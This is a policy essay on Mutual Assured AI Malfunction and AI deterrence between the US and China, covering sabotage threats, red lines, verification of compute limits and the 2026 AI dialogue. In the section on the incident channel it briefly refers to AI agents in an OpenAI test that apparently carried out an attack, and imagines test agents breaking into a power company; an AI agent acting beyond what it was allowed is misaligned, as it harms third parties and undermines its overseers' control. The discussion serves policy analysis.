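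- **Open cyberattacks:** hackers disrupt data centres or their power supply without much effort to hide it.
- **Physical attacks:** missiles or other weapons destroy data centres.
- **Broader hostilities:** the rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If every bid for dominance is likely to end in sabotage, no government should want to fund one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat is credible because frontier AI is fragile. Its data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

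Despite the name, the plan works differently from nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

(cost of attacking + chance of retaliation × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance that the strike disarms the enemy

Suppose an attacker loses 10 units by attacking and another 1,000 if the enemy retaliates. If the attack has a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, the prize must be worth about 122 units to justify it. If the chance is 10%, the prize must be worth 9,100, so weapons that can survive an attack make attacking almost pointless. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, the loser cannot retaliate because the winner dominates it completely.

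Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A rival would attack before the project was finished, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. They want states to make the standoff safer by discussing what would provoke an attack, accepting inspections, and not protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic. The original plan also proposed building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

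The advice against heavy protection conflicts with efforts to prevent the theft of model weights. It implies, as Delaney writes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, that a state that wanted MAIM should not pursue SL5, the highest security level in RAND's scheme. Lower levels could still keep out most criminals, but the most capable foreign intelligence services could steal the model as well as monitor it.

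### Can a rival see what is happening?

Sabotage can stop a bid for dominance only if a rival notices it in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that noticing will be harder than the plan assumes. Spies can count chips and watch data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from the same data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors.

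Arnold worries about two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, conclude that they were for a superintelligence project, and sabotage the effort. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until China had won.

An invented example shows how common false alarms could be even with good intelligence. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and spies recognise 90% of those but also wrongly flag 5% of the ordinary projects. They would report 18 real bids and 49 ordinary projects, so nearly three quarters of their alarms would be false.

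Spying can also make the rivalry worse. A spy who learns how far along a rival is may also learn how to catch up, and a state that expects surveillance may become more secretive or spread false information to look further behind than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes war more likely, but reply that this is true of any race for superintelligence. They also note that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They are right that their plan is not the only source of the danger. But deterrence still needs good information, because a developer who expects to go unnoticed has little reason to fear a threat.

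### Can anyone name a red line?

A state that threatens a rival also has to make clear what the rival should avoid. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states threaten sabotage if a rival lets a huge fleet of AI systems engineer the next generation without human help.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this line comes too late, because a rival has almost no margin for error once such a fleet is running. An earlier line would be hard to draw because AI tends to improve in many fields at once. A model trained to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, and its developers can extend its abilities after training, for example by connecting it to new tools. MIRI, an American non-profit, also wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, so it disagrees about the method more than the aim.

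Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Suppose a company automates 30% of its research this year, 40% next year and 50% the year after. No single step seems worth a war, but together they lead to the recursion a rival state fears.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests a different line, which a state would cross by training a model with some advanced level of cyber ability. This line would be easier to define, but MIRI points out that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A company could cross the line by accident and find out only when it tested the finished model.

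Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja think that talks can gradually clarify where the lines are, and that if talks fail, a small act of sabotage can show that a state has gone too far.

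The power grid example is of limited help because a government notices at once when its grid fails, while automated research takes place inside a company's own buildings, where a rival state would find it harder to see. A vague limit on that research would leave the developer unsure what was allowed and the rival unsure whether the developer had exceeded it.

Inspections could solve part of this problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot see, and it needs the inspections to see it. The state would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets unconnected with AI.

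### Would sabotage work, and at what cost?

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay an AI project. Developers monitor a model closely during training and could restore a copy saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample, and players may take more risks than real governments would.

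In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the more basic objection that a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or a rival successfully sabotages it. Since sabotage might fail, a determined state may as well continue. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the programme. MIRI thinks this would be much more dangerous, because threats of wider punishment are more likely to escalate.

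Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the plan would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It might choose slower and safer methods to avoid provoking an attack, and if it refused to negotiate, others would know its intentions. These are real benefits, but they would only slow the race and give other states better warning, whereas the plan originally promised that states would not try to win it.

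*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

A government considering sabotage would also have to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a similar American warning as evidence that vague threats work. If they are right, the warning should also discourage the cyberattacks on data centres that their own plan requires.

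The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call a threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence against a state seeking complete power, and they expect opinion to change as governments come to understand the stakes. For now, training an AI model is a normal business activity, whereas bombing a data centre is an act of war. The legal position is also uncertain. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) asks whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets if an enemy's armed forces relied on their work.

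Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He put the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless at 70%. If so, he thought there was a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down after such a delay. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that China attacks and the United States backs down. The chance of a damaging attack, whether or not the United States backs down, is 42%. These numbers are his guesses, and others he consulted disagreed with many of them.

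Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the gains from winning the AI race than threaten the competitor. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller also rely on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), but they do not want to disrupt American progress in AI. If a country could withstand a rival's breakthrough, it would have less reason to attack first, and the rival would gain less by hurrying. Resilience hardens a country more than it limits anyone's AI, so the rival could still build a system that it could not control.

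### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on two ways to talk about AI. The White House published its account late on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
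|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | The countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue | The two sides agreed on "the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | They agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish a channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text keeps the term AI. More importantly, neither text defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line.

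A channel could be valuable after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose agents in an American test broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from an American network, and Washington could call to say that nobody had ordered it. But a government that had ordered an attack would say the same. To be believed, Washington might have to hand over records of what the agents did, which could reveal a lot about the best American models. The call might also come late, since OpenAI needed a week after the July attack ended to conclude that its agents had probably carried it out.

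The channel was still unfinished in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from a Russian state news agency, quotes a speech by US Treasury Secretary Bessent, who said the two countries were establishing a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

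Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit took place on 18 and 19 November. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that the dialogue held a separate session or that either side used the channel. The leaders' talks may have served as the exchange due in November. Officials may also have met or passed on warnings in private.

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI. This was the meeting's main AI result, but VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included it, so there is no joint text that either government could hold the other to.

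Bessent also described it in two ways. In one version, reported by The Straits Times, people should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In another, "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. A drone that chose its own targets during a battle would break the first rule, but might not break the second if a general had ordered the operation.

Either rule would also need to define what counts as human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions. He warned that without clear limits, commanders on either side might come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved but may have no real control.

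### Limits on use and limits on capability

The Shenzhen understanding limits how armed forces may use AI. It does not stop either country from building a system that could run a war by itself, or keeping one ready. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

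A limit on use is easier to accept than a limit on capability because a state gives up less, but it is also easier to break. Commanders who have a fully autonomous system can remove the human from the decision within minutes, when they are most tempted to. If neither side had built such a system, a state that broke the agreement would need time to develop one, and its rival might notice. A limit on use also cannot protect against an agent that acts without instructions or a thief who is not party to the agreement, so those dangers require limiting the capability itself.

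Neither government has agreed to that. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to the Straits Times. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, although he added in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful". Alexandr Wang, who had helped to propose MAIM, wrote in an essay published on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine people controlling a system a thousand times smarter than they are. He wanted researchers to leave their "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

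### What could inspectors check?

An agreement to limit capability would have to limit something that inspectors can measure. MIRI suggests the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, because outsiders can monitor these more easily than the abilities of a model. It admits that such limits would also delay some of the benefits of AI. The possible targets differ greatly in how much an outsider can check today:

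| What an agreement might limit | What outsiders can check now | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Few factories make the most advanced chips, so production and sales records allow a rough count | A register of chips and a way to confirm where each one is |
| Data centres | Satellites can see large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Visits to find out which chips are inside and who uses them |
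| Training runs | Very little, unless the developer discloses it | Trustworthy records of what the chips have computed |
| Finished models | Anyone with access can test a model's abilities | Access to unreleased models, and proof that no hidden copies exist |

Cold War satellites could count missile silos because a silo has only one purpose, whereas a data centre has many. Suppose a treaty bans any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations per second, would reach that limit in about 29 days. It would need well over 100 megawatts of power, so a satellite would probably find it. But the site would look much the same from above if it were used for those 29 days to answer customers' questions instead.

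The developer might also divide the work among ten smaller sites, if it could connect them well enough. Or its researchers might find a method that needed only a tenth as much computing. They could then train the model the treaty was meant to prevent with 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, without breaking the rule. Unless the treaty lowered its limit as methods improved, it would gradually stop limiting capability.

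Hendrycks and Khoja think new methods could help, including location checks on chips and inspections by AI systems, and call the early work promising. Writing in AI Frontiers, Arnold warns against relying on tools that do not exist yet, since they may arrive after the dangerous models do. At present, an agreement could roughly limit known chips and large data centres. A limit on training runs or on the abilities of secret models would depend mostly on trust or espionage.

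Better inspections would create a security problem, because a Chinese or American inspector who could confirm what a data centre in the other country was computing might also learn how to build the model. RAND's highest security level is meant to keep foreign intelligence services out of such buildings, but a treaty might require operators to admit some of those services' experts.
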